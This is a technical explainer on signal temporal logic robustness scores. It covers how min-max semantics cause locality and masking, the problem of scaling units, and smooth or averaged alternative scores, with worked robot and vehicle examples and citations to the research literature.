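# Masking in min-max robustness scores for signal temporal logic, and the alternative scores

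## How signal temporal logic scores a trajectory

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed, a circuit's voltage or a robot's position. Typical requirements are "always keep at least one metre from the wall" and "reach the goal within 10 seconds". An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program checks recorded or simulated behaviour against it. STL dates from 2004 and extends linear temporal logic, which computer scientists use to state what a program or digital circuit must do over a sequence of discrete steps. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) explains that STL makes time continuous and allows the basic statements to be inequalities between real numbers.

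An STL formula is either true or false for a given trajectory. It also assigns the trajectory a robustness score. The sign of the score shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its size shows by how much the trajectory satisfies or violates it. The standard definition of the score uses only minimum, maximum and a change of sign, so it can be called min-max robustness.

### Conditions and margins

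A trajectory x, which many papers call a signal or a trace, gives the values x(t) of a system's variables at every time t. The simplest requirement is a condition at a single moment, f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where the function f turns the variables into one number, called the margin. For a speed limit of 100, f is 100 minus the speed, so a car at 90 has a margin of 10 and a car at 130 has a margin of −30.

The logic does not determine f. The same speed limit could be written as "1 minus speed/100 is at least 0", and the car at 90 would then have a margin of 0.1. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) therefore stresses that the choice of f is part of the formula. Two formulas can be satisfied by exactly the same trajectories and still produce different scores. The choice matters most when one requirement mixes metres with kilometres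 per hour, because min and max compare the raw numbers.

### Building requirements out of conditions

Larger formulas grow from conditions by a short grammar:

φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

A formula φ is the constant "true", a condition, "not" in front of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "until". A part of a formula that is itself a formula is called a subformula. The other operators are abbreviations. "Or", φ₁ ∨ φ₂, stands for ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂). "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, stands for true U[a,b] φ. "Always", G[a,b] φ, stands for ¬F[a,b] ¬φ, which means that there is no time in the window at which φ fails. Some authors write F as a diamond and G as a box.

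The interval [a,b] is measured from the time of evaluation. With a = 2 and b = 3, the formula F[a,b] φ at time 10 requires φ to hold at some time between 12 and 13. Operators can be nested, so short formulas can express fairly complex behaviour. "Always, if p, then eventually q" is a response requirement with a deadline. "Eventually, always φ" requires a system to reach φ and keep satisfying it for the length of the inner window.

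The "until" formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold at some time in the window and φ₁ to hold from now until then. Definitions differ on whether φ₁ must still hold at the moment φ₂ does, and this can change the score.

### The min-max definition

A yes-or-no answer omits how narrowly a signal meets or violates a requirement, which matters in physical systems. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out that under the requirement x ≤ c, a value slightly above c and a value far above c both count as violations, although noise or a rounding error could account for the first. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two trajectories that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One barely meets it, and a little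 bounded noise makes it fail.

Fainekos and Pappas worked out a numerical reading for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler reformulated it for STL a year later. Their presentation shows how little has to change. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. Then "and" is the minimum of two values, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is a minus sign. Now put the margin in place of the ±1 at the bottom of the formula and leave every other rule alone. With ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t, the full definition is:

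| Formula | In words | Score at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the condition holds now | f(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both hold | min( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) ) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one holds | max( ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t) ) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | min of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time in the window | max of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
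| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ comes true in the window, and φ₁ holds until then | max over t′ from t+a to t+b of min( ρ(φ₂, t′), smallest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ ) |

The constant "true" and a minimum over no entries both score +∞. In continuous time, the minimum and maximum over a window become the infimum and supremum. The score of a whole trajectory is its score at time 0. This is still the standard definition. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the same rules, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), an overview for roboticists, credits the score to Donzé and Maler.

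### A worked example

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from a wall and eventually come within 2 metres of a charging station. Let d be its distance to the wall and s its distance to the station. The formula is G(d − 1 ≥ 0) ∧ F(2 − s ≥ 0), where both windows cover the whole run of five samples.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall, d | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
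| Margin, d − 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance to station, s | 9 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Margin, 2 − s | −7 | −4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

The calculation runs from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the wall row: min(3, 1.5, 2, 0.5, 2.5) = 0.5.
2. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in the station row: max(−7, −4, 0.8, 1, 1.2) = 1.2.
3. "And" takes the smaller of the two results: min(0.5, 1.2) = 0.5.

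The robot meets the requirement with a score of 0.5, which comes from a single condition at a single time step, the clearance at step 3. If the robot instead had to come near the station by step 1, "eventually" would take the maximum of −7 and −4, which is −4, and the whole formula would score min(0.5, −4) = −4.

The score rises to 1 if the formula is changed to "keep clear of the wall until you are near the station". Arrival at step 3 scores 1, the smaller of the station margin at that step (1) and the smallest wall margin before it (1.5). Arrival at step 2 scores 0.8, and arrival at step 4 scores 0.5 because the close pass at step 3 now comes before arrival. The formula's score is the highest of these, 1. If the formula also requires clearance at the moment of arrival, arrival at step 3 scores only 0.5 and the formula's score is 0.8.

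### Soundness, and why zero settles nothing

The robustness score is sound, meaning that the trajectory satisfies φ at time t if ρ(φ, t) > 0 and violates it if ρ(φ, t) < 0. This follows from the rules in the table. If a minimum is positive, every entry is positive, as "and" and "always" require. If a maximum or supremum is positive, at least one entry is positive, which is enough for "or" and "eventually". Negation flips the sign of the score, which swaps satisfaction and violation. Applying this reasoning rule by rule, starting from the margins, covers formulas of any depth.

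Soundness does not cover a score of exactly zero, and no convention can fix this. At x = 0, the conditions x ≥ 0 and x > 0 both have a margin of 0, but the first is true and the second is false. As Fainekos and Pappas explain, a point on the edge of a region is at distance zero from the edge whether or not the region includes that point. Banning strict inequalities does not help, because x ≥ 0 and its negation both score 0 at x = 0, and only one of them can be true.

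A score of 0 need not even mean that the trajectory is close to failing. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a trajectory that stays at 0 forever, scored against the requirement "always, x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0". It scores 0, even though no trajectory can break this requirement.

Papers use different conventions for a score of exactly 0. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) counts it as a pass, whereas *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) accepts only scores above 0. The difference is harmless as long as a search aims for a clearly positive score and does not stop at 0.

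### The perturbation guarantee

The size of the score has an exact meaning too. Suppose a trajectory meets its requirement with score r, and sensor noise or a gust of wind then shifts every margin, at every time, by at most δ, where δ is smaller than r. The disturbed trajectory still meets the requirement. Two lines carry the proof. If a and b are two scores before the disturbance and a′ and b′ the same scores after it, each within δ of its old value, then

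min(a′, b′) ≥ min(a − δ, b − δ) = min(a, b) − δ

max(a′, b′) ≥ max(a − δ, b − δ) = max(a, b) − δ

The matching upper bounds hold with +δ, and a minus sign swaps the upper and lower bounds. So no operator magnifies the disturbance, however deeply the operators are nested. The new score is at least r − δ, which is positive, so by soundness the disturbed trajectory still satisfies the formula. The same argument shows that a trajectory with score −r still fails after any disturbance smaller than r. The robot above still passes if the error in every distance is less than half a metre.

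Fainekos and Pappas proved the guarantee for whole trajectories. Their margin is the distance from the current value to the edge of the region where the condition holds, so a score of r puts a tube of radius r around the trajectory, and the trajectories inside the tube either all meet the requirement or all violate it. One simulation can therefore stand for many. If all runs from nearby starting points stay within δ of the simulated one, and its score exceeds δ, then all of them meet the requirement. Donzé and Maler restated the result for the margins themselves, which makes it valid for any f, but r is then in the units of f. If f is the squared distance to the wall minus 1, a slack of 0.5 is in square metres, not metres.

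The tube is safe but often smaller than it could be. Fainekos and Pappas distinguish the score, which they call the robustness estimate, from the robustness degree, the true distance to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict. Take a trajectory that stays at 0 and the requirement "always, between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1". The value can move almost 2 units in either direction without violating the requirement, so the degree is 2. The score is only 1, because each range has an edge 1 unit from 0 and the score considers the ranges separately instead of combining them. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score equals the degree when a trajectory satisfies a formula whose only temporal or logical operators are "and" and "always". The guarantee covers changes in value but not delays, for which Donzé and Maler introduced a separate measure, time robustness.

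### Monitoring, falsification, synthesis and reward

The oldest use of the score is monitoring, which means computing and reporting the score of a given trajectory. The rules work from the margins upwards, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, according to the survey by Bartocci and colleagues. A monitor can also run while the data are still coming in. The method of Deshmukh and colleagues keeps a range that contains every score the finished trajectory could still get. Suppose x has stayed at 1 for the first five seconds of a ten-second run. For "always x > 0", the final score can still be anything up to 1, so the simulation has to continue. For "eventually x > 0", the final score is already at least 1, so the simulation can stop. In most of their experiments, on automotive models and student coursework, stopping early saved 10 to 20 percent of the simulation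 time, with an overhead of under 1 percent.

A system with random behaviour has a distribution of scores rather than a single score. In 2013, Bartocci and colleagues simulated a chemical reaction network that drifts towards either a high or a low concentration, and asked whether it would settle above a threshold of 300. About 46 percent of runs did. The scores averaged about 170 in those runs and about −240 in the others, so the system was not hovering around the threshold, which the percentage alone could not rule out.

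The other uses optimise the score. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) defines two problems for a system that responds to a control input u(t). Falsification searches for an input whose trajectory breaks the requirement, by minimising ρ(φ, 0) over the permitted inputs until it turns negative. Synthesis searches for an input whose trajectory meets the requirement, by maximising ρ(φ, 0) over the same inputs until it turns positive. Both searches can stop once the score has the required sign because the score is sound.

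A numerical score is useful because a yes or no gives a search almost no information. In their example, a vehicle must keep its speed at or below 100 for ten minutes. Runs that peak at 80 and 95 both pass, so the pass results alone don't help an engineer find a fault. The runs score 20 and 5, so the second is the better place to look for a violation.

The score can also be used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026), which extends robustness scores to a more expressive logic, names this use as a direction for future work, and *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) is about training agents on STL requirements. An agent whose only measure of the requirement is the score gets no extra reward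 for progress that leaves the score unchanged.

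## What min and max leave out

The robot's score of 0.5 in the worked example came from one margin at one time step. Every min-max score arises this way, because min and max each return one of their inputs and discard the rest. In 2019, Mehdipour and colleagues named two consequences of this, locality and masking. Locality means the score depends on the trajectory at only one time step. Masking means one subformula sets the score, and changes in the others do not affect it.

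A score can depend on a single time step without masking any condition, and vice versa. "Always stay below the speed limit" has only one condition, so there is no other condition to mask, but its score still comes from a single time step. "Position above 5 and battery above 30", checked at one moment, involves only one time step, but one of the two conditions still sets the score alone. Most useful requirements combine conditions across time, so they have both problems.

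The vocabulary varies between papers. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call masking "shadowing". Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, use "masking" for something unrelated, arrays of zeros and ones that select time steps so that software can process them in parallel. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe masking as satisfied subformulas suppressing gradient information from violated ones. With exact min and max, this happens only in an "or". In an "and", the most badly violated subformula determines the score, so the satisfied and less badly violated ones have no effect on it.

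The critical time step is the moment whose margin equals the score. In a nested formula, it is the time selected by the innermost operator. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with G[0,10] F[1,3] (x ≥ 0). In its example, "always" selects time 2 as the start of the worst window, and "eventually" then selects time 3, where x is largest in that window. Lowering x at time 3 lowers the score, so the critical time step is 3. For "until", the critical time step comes from whichever of the two subformulas has the smaller score at the best arrival time.

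### Why the other terms drop out

Many searches improve a trajectory by following the gradient of its score. Let m be the minimum of the scores ρ₁, …, ρₙ, and suppose that ρₖ is the only smallest one. Then

∂m/∂ρₖ = 1, and ∂m/∂ρᵢ = 0 for every other i.

A maximum likewise has derivative 1 with respect to its largest term and 0 with respect to the others. In a nested formula, the chain rule multiplies these derivatives along each path from the whole formula down to a margin, so a path with a single 0 contributes nothing. Without ties, exactly one path contributes, and it ends at the critical time step t\*. A small change to the trajectory therefore changes the score by exactly the change in f(x(t\*)), where f is the function in the critical condition (with a minus sign if the condition is under a "not").

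A controller chooses inputs, though, and these determine the trajectory. Inputs before t\* can affect the score because they help determine x(t\*), but the score's gradient with respect to inputs after t\* is zero. The robot in the worked example passed closest to the wall at step 3, so the gradient contains no information about how it should move from step 3 to step 4.

Ties make things worse. Take min(−2, −2). Raising one term to −1.9 leaves the minimum at −2, whereas lowering one term to −2.1 lowers the minimum to −2.1. As Varnai and Dimarogonas point out, the minimum rises only if every tied term rises, and they look for scores in which any one of them is enough, a property they call shadow-lifting. Ties are also common in practice, because maximising a minimum tends to produce them. The search raises the lowest term until it meets the next lowest, and from then on it has to raise both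 together. (A maximum has the opposite behaviour at a tie. Raising any tied term raises it, and it falls only if they all fall.)

Smoothing the corners of min and max makes the gradient better behaved, but smoothing alone doesn't determine how much the other terms should count. A gradient-free search doesn't help much either, since it still compares scores. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) points out that in falsification, the optimiser can't detect that a test case is strictly better than the previous one if both have the same score. When "p and q" is true, the min-max score depends only on whichever of p and q has the lower robustness.

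### A distant goal can hide a collision

Suppose a robot must always keep clear of the obstacle and eventually reach the goal. The formula is G(c ≥ 0) ∧ F(g ≥ 0), where c is the clearance margin, negative inside the obstacle, and g is the goal margin, negative outside the goal. Early in the search, g never rises above −3.

| Run | Smallest clearance margin | Best goal margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
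| Passes the obstacle safely | 0.2 | −3 | −3 |
| Collides with the obstacle | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Collides but gets nearer to the goal | −2 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The score is sound on all three runs, since each violates the requirement, but it is a poor guide to improvement. The total is −3 whether the robot clears the obstacle by 0.2 or crashes into it with a margin of −2, so the shortfall at the goal masks the collision. The third run scores higher than the safe one. If driving through the obstacle is a shortcut, an optimiser will take it, because the score rises as long as the collision is less severe than the shortfall at the goal.

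The collision starts to affect the score once the goal margin rises above −2, but by then the search may be stuck on a path that collides. Suppose the colliding robot now reaches a goal margin of −1. Its score is −2, set by the collision. A detour around the obstacle takes longer, and if the robot runs out of time with a goal margin of −2.5, the detour scores −2.5. A search that accepts only improvements will reject this detour, even if a slightly faster one would satisfy the whole requirement.

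Locality and masking matter for searches that improve a trajectory step by step, such as gradient methods and reinforcement learning, and for choosing between trajectories with the same verdict. A solver that always found the highest possible score would still return a satisfying trajectory whenever one has a positive score, because every violating trajectory scores lower.

### Progress, surplus and further harm

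Min-max scores do not reflect several kinds of change, and a designer may want a score to reward some kinds but not others.

One thing min and max leave out is progress that falls short of success. If the colliding robot improves its collision margin from −2 to −0.5 while its goal margin stays at −3, the score remains −3. The same happens over time. Suppose a car exceeds its speed limit by 30 for a moment and by 10 for the following minute. A controller that removes the minute of speeding but not the peak still scores −30.

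Min and max also leave out surplus margin, the amount by which a trajectory does better than it must. Varnai and Dimarogonas compare an "and" whose parts score 1, 1 and 1 with one whose parts score 1, 10 and 10. The minimum is 1 in both cases. Mehdipour and colleagues show the effect over time with two systems whose output should exceed 1.2 at some point in the first second. One output spikes above the threshold briefly and the other stays above it for much longer, but both score 0.3 because they have the same peak.

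Surplus also affects which plan a solver returns. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta planned routes for a robot that had to visit one region between steps 6 and 10 and another between steps 11 and 15, while avoiding an obstacle. An exact solver found two different routes with the same maximum score of 1. The robot reached its best margin in each region only at the last step allowed, step 10 for the first and step 15 for the second. Arriving earlier or staying longer would not have raised the min-max score.

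They argue that such solutions are brittle. Suppose a signal must exceed 0.9 at one or more steps from 1 to 4. One signal does so with a margin of 0.1 at step 1 only, and another does so with the same margin at every step. A disturbance slightly larger than 0.1 at step 1 makes the first signal fail, while the second still passes. This is a good argument if disturbances affect individual steps. If a disturbance lowers the signal by more than 0.1 at all four steps, both signals fail, and the min-max score measures this worst case. The extra steps give the second signal more chances to meet the requirement, but how much they help depends on the noise.

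Finally, min and max leave out further harm once something worse has happened. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for a vehicle that must always stay below a speed of 10. The monitor reports the highest score the run could still achieve. This bound drops below zero at time 20 and reaches −5 at time 30. It stays at −5 even though the vehicle slows to a permitted speed at time 35 and breaks the limit again from 40 to 45. The paper calls the failure to report the second episode "violation masking" and the wider failure to follow the signal's ups and downs "evolution masking". In the terms used here, both are effects of locality, since the same condition fails or recovers at different times. The paper's remedy is to report separately, at each moment, how far the current value is from causing a violation.

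The min-max score can also hide a violation of one subformula behind a worse violation of another. In a falsification test, Mehdipour and colleagues required a simulated car to keep its engine at or below 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and its speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds. When they minimised the min-max score, the resulting run broke the speed limit after 20 seconds, but the engine violation alone determined the score. A search of this kind finds a fault, but it does not favour runs in which both faults are as severe as possible, which an engineer deciding what to repair first might want.

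### Masking by units

Sometimes one subformula masks another only because of the units. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta consider a robot that must have a position above 5 and a battery level above 30. Position runs from 0 to 10 and battery level from 0 to 100. At position 6, the position margin is 1. The battery margin is 1 at level 31 and 70 at full charge. The score is the smaller margin, so it is 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100.

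They fix this by normalising each variable to run from −1 to 1 and taking half the difference between its value and its threshold. This is the same as dividing the original margin by the width of the variable's range. The position margin becomes 1/10 = 0.1, and the battery margin becomes (battery − 30)/100.

| Battery level | Raw score | Normalised position margin | Normalised battery margin | Normalised score |
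|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Normalisation is an improvement because the score now reflects a nearly exhausted battery. But the score is still a minimum, so at battery levels from 40 upwards the position masks the battery again. Normalisation also relies on sensible ranges. If the designer had given position a range of 0 to 100, its normalised margin would be 0.01, and the score would again be the same for every battery level from 31 to 100. The choice of range determines how many metres count as much as a given amount of battery charge, and the logic has no rule for choosing it.

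Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) call this the scale problem in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*. Their example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4000 rpm. At each moment the score is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. To violate the requirement, a search must find a fast engine and a slow car at the same time. At 1000 rpm the engine term is 3000, so changes in speed don't affect the score. At a speed of 50, the speed term is 30 and sets the score only once the engine passes 3970 rpm. If the engineer switches to revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000, and the same speed term has no effect until the engine is within half a revolution per minute of the limit. The change of units makes the search harder even though the car and the requirement are the same.

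Normalisation has to come before the min or max. Dividing the final score by a constant can't restore terms that the min or max discarded, and it can make a good score look weak. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of the requirement "speed stays below 50, or the engine exceeds 2700 rpm at some time", with a score of 45. Dividing by 2100, the wider of the two conditions' ranges, gives about 0.02. If the 45 comes from the speed condition, whose largest possible margin is 50, a nearly perfect result looks like a narrow pass. The paper instead scales by the range of the subformula that sets the score.

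Better scaling may not be enough. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) cites 2019 experiments that showed the limits of adapting the scales. Zhang and colleagues add that replacing min and max with sums and products doesn't remove the scale problem, and they doubt that any fixed pair of operators would. Their method tries to falsify one subformula at a time and uses the results to choose the next, so it never combines the two scores.

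### The case for keeping the worst point

All these complaints concern information that the min-max score leaves out, but the score has its perturbation guarantee because it leaves that information out. Consider an "always" requirement over four time steps with margins of 0.1, 5, 5 and 5. Their minimum is 0.1 and their average is 3.775. A disturbance of 0.2 at the first step breaks the requirement, so the average overstates how much disturbance the trajectory can take, as would any score above 0.1. The maximum is just as exact for "eventually". In the worked example, a disturbance must exceed 1.2 to push every station margin below zero.

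*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) points out that mean-based scores designed to keep the correct sign can give an "and" a value above the minimum. A positive score still implies that the trajectory meets the requirement, but its size is no longer a guaranteed margin.

For a hard safety limit, ignoring surplus elsewhere is also the right policy. Damera and colleagues describe a robot arm that hands a part to a person and must stay out of the person's reaching zone until it has picked up the part. An arm that crosses the zone for a third of a second violates the requirement at fewer than twenty samples out of hundreds or thousands. Suppose its margin is −0.02 at 20 samples and 0.04 at the other 980. The minimum is −0.02, however long the arm waits safely afterwards. A plain average is about 0.039, because the safe samples outweigh the violation, and more waiting would bring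 it closer to 0.04. According to Damera and colleagues, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, who developed averaging scores themselves, observe in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) that a score based only on the most critical time suits control in safety-critical applications.

Credit for partial progress can mislead a search. Varnai and Dimarogonas had a simulated robot learn to keep visiting two nearby regions, each at least once every 4 seconds, and ran the learning algorithm 25 times with each of several scores. Without extra guidance from a feedback controller, the algorithm found a feasible solution in 21 runs with the min-max score, 15 with their new score, and 12 with the arithmetic-geometric mean score of Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta. They conjecture that the mean score rewards improvements in individual terms so much that the search often settles on a route the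 robot cannot physically complete. With guidance, the algorithm succeeded in every run with both min-max and the new score, and it met the task 20 to 25 percent sooner with the new score. One task and 25 runs per score cannot establish that min-max is safer in general, but the results are evidence against assuming that a more informative score always makes learning more reliable.

A single requirement often contains parts that call for different treatment. In "always keep clear of the obstacle and eventually reach the goal", extra clearance at one moment should not compensate for a collision at another, whereas a robot that has not yet reached the goal needs some credit for getting closer. Min and max treat both parts the same way. The case for a replacement that counts other time steps or subformulas depends on what a search gains by looking beyond the worst one, and on how much of the guarantee,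 in the sign or size of the score, is lost.

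## Smooth versions of min and max

The gradient of a minimum jumps from one term to another wherever the two tie for lowest. One family of alternative scores removes these jumps by replacing each min and max with a smooth function that approximates it. *Smooth Operator* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) did this for metric temporal logic, and its formulas apply to STL unchanged.

Kinks can stop a gradient-based solver even though they occupy almost none of the space of possible trajectories. Pant, Abbas and Mangharam give an example in the longer *Technical Report* (2017). They asked a standard gradient-based solver to move a point as far as possible from a square with corners at (±1, ±1), starting from the square's centre. The best reachable points were the corners of the search area, such as (2.5, 2.5), but the solver moved along the diagonal, where the distance function has a kink, and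 stopped at (1, 1). A gradient search may keep reaching kinks because the score can rise fastest along them.

### The log-sum-exp approximation

For m terms and a sharpness parameter β > 0, the smooth maximum and minimum are:

smax(a₁, …, aₘ) = (1/β) ln( exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₘ) )

smin(a₁, …, aₘ) = −(1/β) ln( exp(−βa₁) + … + exp(−βaₘ) )

Pant and colleagues call the parameter k. The letter β comes from Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*. The exponentials magnify the differences between terms, so the largest one dominates the sum, and the logarithm and the division by β restore the original scale. If a₁ is the largest term, the sum inside smax lies between exp(βa₁) and m·exp(βa₁). Taking logarithms gives the error bounds:

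max ≤ smax ≤ max + ln(m)/β

min − ln(m)/β ≤ smin ≤ min

The error is largest when all terms are equal. With β = 10, an "always" requirement over five time steps, each with a margin of 0.1, has a smooth score of 0.1 − ln(5)/10, about −0.061, so a trajectory that meets the requirement gets a negative score. The error for "eventually" has the opposite sign. Five margins of −0.1 give −0.1 + ln(5)/10, about 0.061, so a trajectory that never meets the condition gets a positive score. A synthesis search that stops at the first positive score could return this trajectory as a success.

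Errors accumulate in nested formulas. Pant and colleagues prove that an operator with m terms adds at most ln(m)/β to the largest error among its subformulas. In one of their tests, a robot must avoid a square and eventually enter a target, both over 21 time steps. Each of the two temporal operators has an error of up to ln(21)/β, and the "and" adds up to ln(2)/β to the larger of the two, for a total of at most about 3.7/β. Smoothing the distance function adds a little more. The target is 0.5 wide, so no trajectory can score above 0.25. The 3.7/β bound is 0.37 at β = 10 and doesn't fall below 0.25 until β reaches about 15.

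Typical errors are smaller than the bound. On random trajectories for five formulas, Pant and colleagues found root-mean-square errors of no more than about 0.04. When they planned flights for two quadrotors, the final smooth score was 0.411 and the exact score was 0.369. That plan satisfied the specification, but the same error would give a failing plan with an exact score of −0.03 a positive smooth score. Their formulation allows an extra constraint that the smooth score must be at least as large as the error bound, which guarantees an exact score of at least 0. The constraint also rules out satisfying trajectories with small margins.

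### What smoothing gains

The quadrotor test is good evidence that smoothing helps a gradient search. Two quadrotors had to reach a target zone, respect altitude limits, avoid an obstacle and keep apart. Pant and colleagues started from three plans that violated the requirement. Maximising the smooth score produced plans with exact scores of about 0.369 each time. The same solver reached 0.180 when maximising the exact score directly, and simulated annealing, a gradient-free method, found a satisfying plan in one run out of three. The exact-score solver left the second quadrotor near the edge of the target zone, although the two aircraft were far enough apart to allow a better position. Pant and colleagues conjecture that the solver got stuck at a kink in the exact score.

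The comparison with exact optimisation is more mixed. A mixed-integer solver needs no smoothing because it represents each min and max with yes-or-no variables, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. On the robot problem above, such a solver failed to maximise the score within 100 hours, while the smooth method averaged 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. Another test required keeping a room between 22 and 28 °C during working hours, and the best possible score was 3. *Smooth Operator* reported an average of −2.71 for the mixed-integer solver and 2.99 for the smooth method. After a bug fix, the technical report corrected this comparison to 3.0 in 0.62 seconds for the mixed-integer solver and 2.99 in 0.32 seconds for the smooth method.

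### How much signal reaches the other terms

Differentiating smin gives each term's weight in the gradient:

wᵢ = exp(−βaᵢ) / ( exp(−βa₁) + … + exp(−βaₘ) )

These weights are a softmax over the negated terms, so they are all positive and sum to 1. Every time step and every subformula therefore has some effect on the score. (Gilpin and colleagues omit the minus signs from their printed gradient. Without them, the largest term would get the largest weight.) When m terms tie, each gets a weight of 1/m, and raising any one of them raises the score, so smoothing fixes the problem that an exact minimum has at ties.

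When the margins are not tied, the weights fall off exponentially. For example, an "always" requirement might have one tight step with a margin of 0.1 and four slack steps with margins of 0.8.

| β | Weight of the tight step | Weight of each slack step | Smooth score (exact: 0.1) | Largest possible error, ln(5)/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.166 | −0.994 | 1.609 |
| 3 | 0.671 | 0.082 | −0.033 | 0.536 |
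| 10 | 0.996 | 0.0009 | 0.0996 | 0.161 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.00000003 | 0.1000 | 0.064 |

At β = 10, a slack step has about a thousandth of the tight step's influence. In a nested formula the weights multiply, so a margin with a weight of 0.0009 at each of two levels has a combined weight of less than one millionth. At β = 1 the slack steps affect the score noticeably, but the score is wrong by more than 1 and has the wrong sign.

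No choice of β avoids this trade-off. A term that lies g above the minimum gets exp(−βg) times the weight of the lowest term. To guarantee a positive smooth score for every "always" with an exact score of r, β must exceed ln(m)/r, because all m margins might be equal. The higher term's relative weight is then below m^(−g/r). With five time steps, r = 0.1 and g = 0.7, this bound is 5⁻⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, and more time steps make it smaller. The right β also depends on the units, since multiplying every margin by 100 has the same effect on the weights as multiplying β by 100.

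In the example of the robot that could take a shortcut through an obstacle, the safe run had a clearance margin of 0.2 and a goal margin of −3, and the colliding run had −2 and −2.5. If smin combines the two margins at β = 1, the safe run scores −3.04 and the colliding run −2.97, so an optimiser would still choose the colliding run. At β = 0.5 the scores are −3.37 and −3.65, which puts the safe run ahead, but smin can now differ from the true minimum by up to 1.4 for this single "and".

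*STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes log-sum-exp as smoothing the score without addressing masking. That is fair at high β, except when values are nearly tied for the min or max.

*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a search with five terms and a sharpness of 25. The paper uses the Gilpin measure, described below, whose minimum is also log-sum-exp. When the search maximised an "and", only the lowest term rose noticeably at each iteration, until another term became the lowest. All five terms turned positive after many iterations. When the search maximised an "or", only the highest term rose, so the search never switched to a different alternative. This is a problem if the alternative that looks best at the start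 is unreachable.

One compromise is to start with a small β and raise it during the search, so that many terms influence the early steps and the final score is accurate. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as common practice in deep learning. Uzun and colleagues object that in trajectory optimisation it requires additional decision variables and may disrupt the solver's convergence guarantees. Raising β also brings the masking back, so late in the search the worst subformula again determines any remaining trade-offs.

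### The Gilpin measure: a smooth score that never overstates

The false positives of log-sum-exp come from its maximum, which lies above the exact one. Gilpin and colleagues keep the log-sum-exp minimum, with a sharpness k₁, and replace the maximum with a weighted average:

smax(a₁, …, aₘ) = ( a₁ exp(k₂a₁) + … + aₘ exp(k₂aₘ) ) / ( exp(k₂a₁) + … + exp(k₂aₘ) )

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so this function never exceeds the exact maximum. For five margins of −0.1 it gives −0.1, which removes the false positive described above. It equals the plain average at k₂ = 0 and approaches the maximum as k₂ grows.

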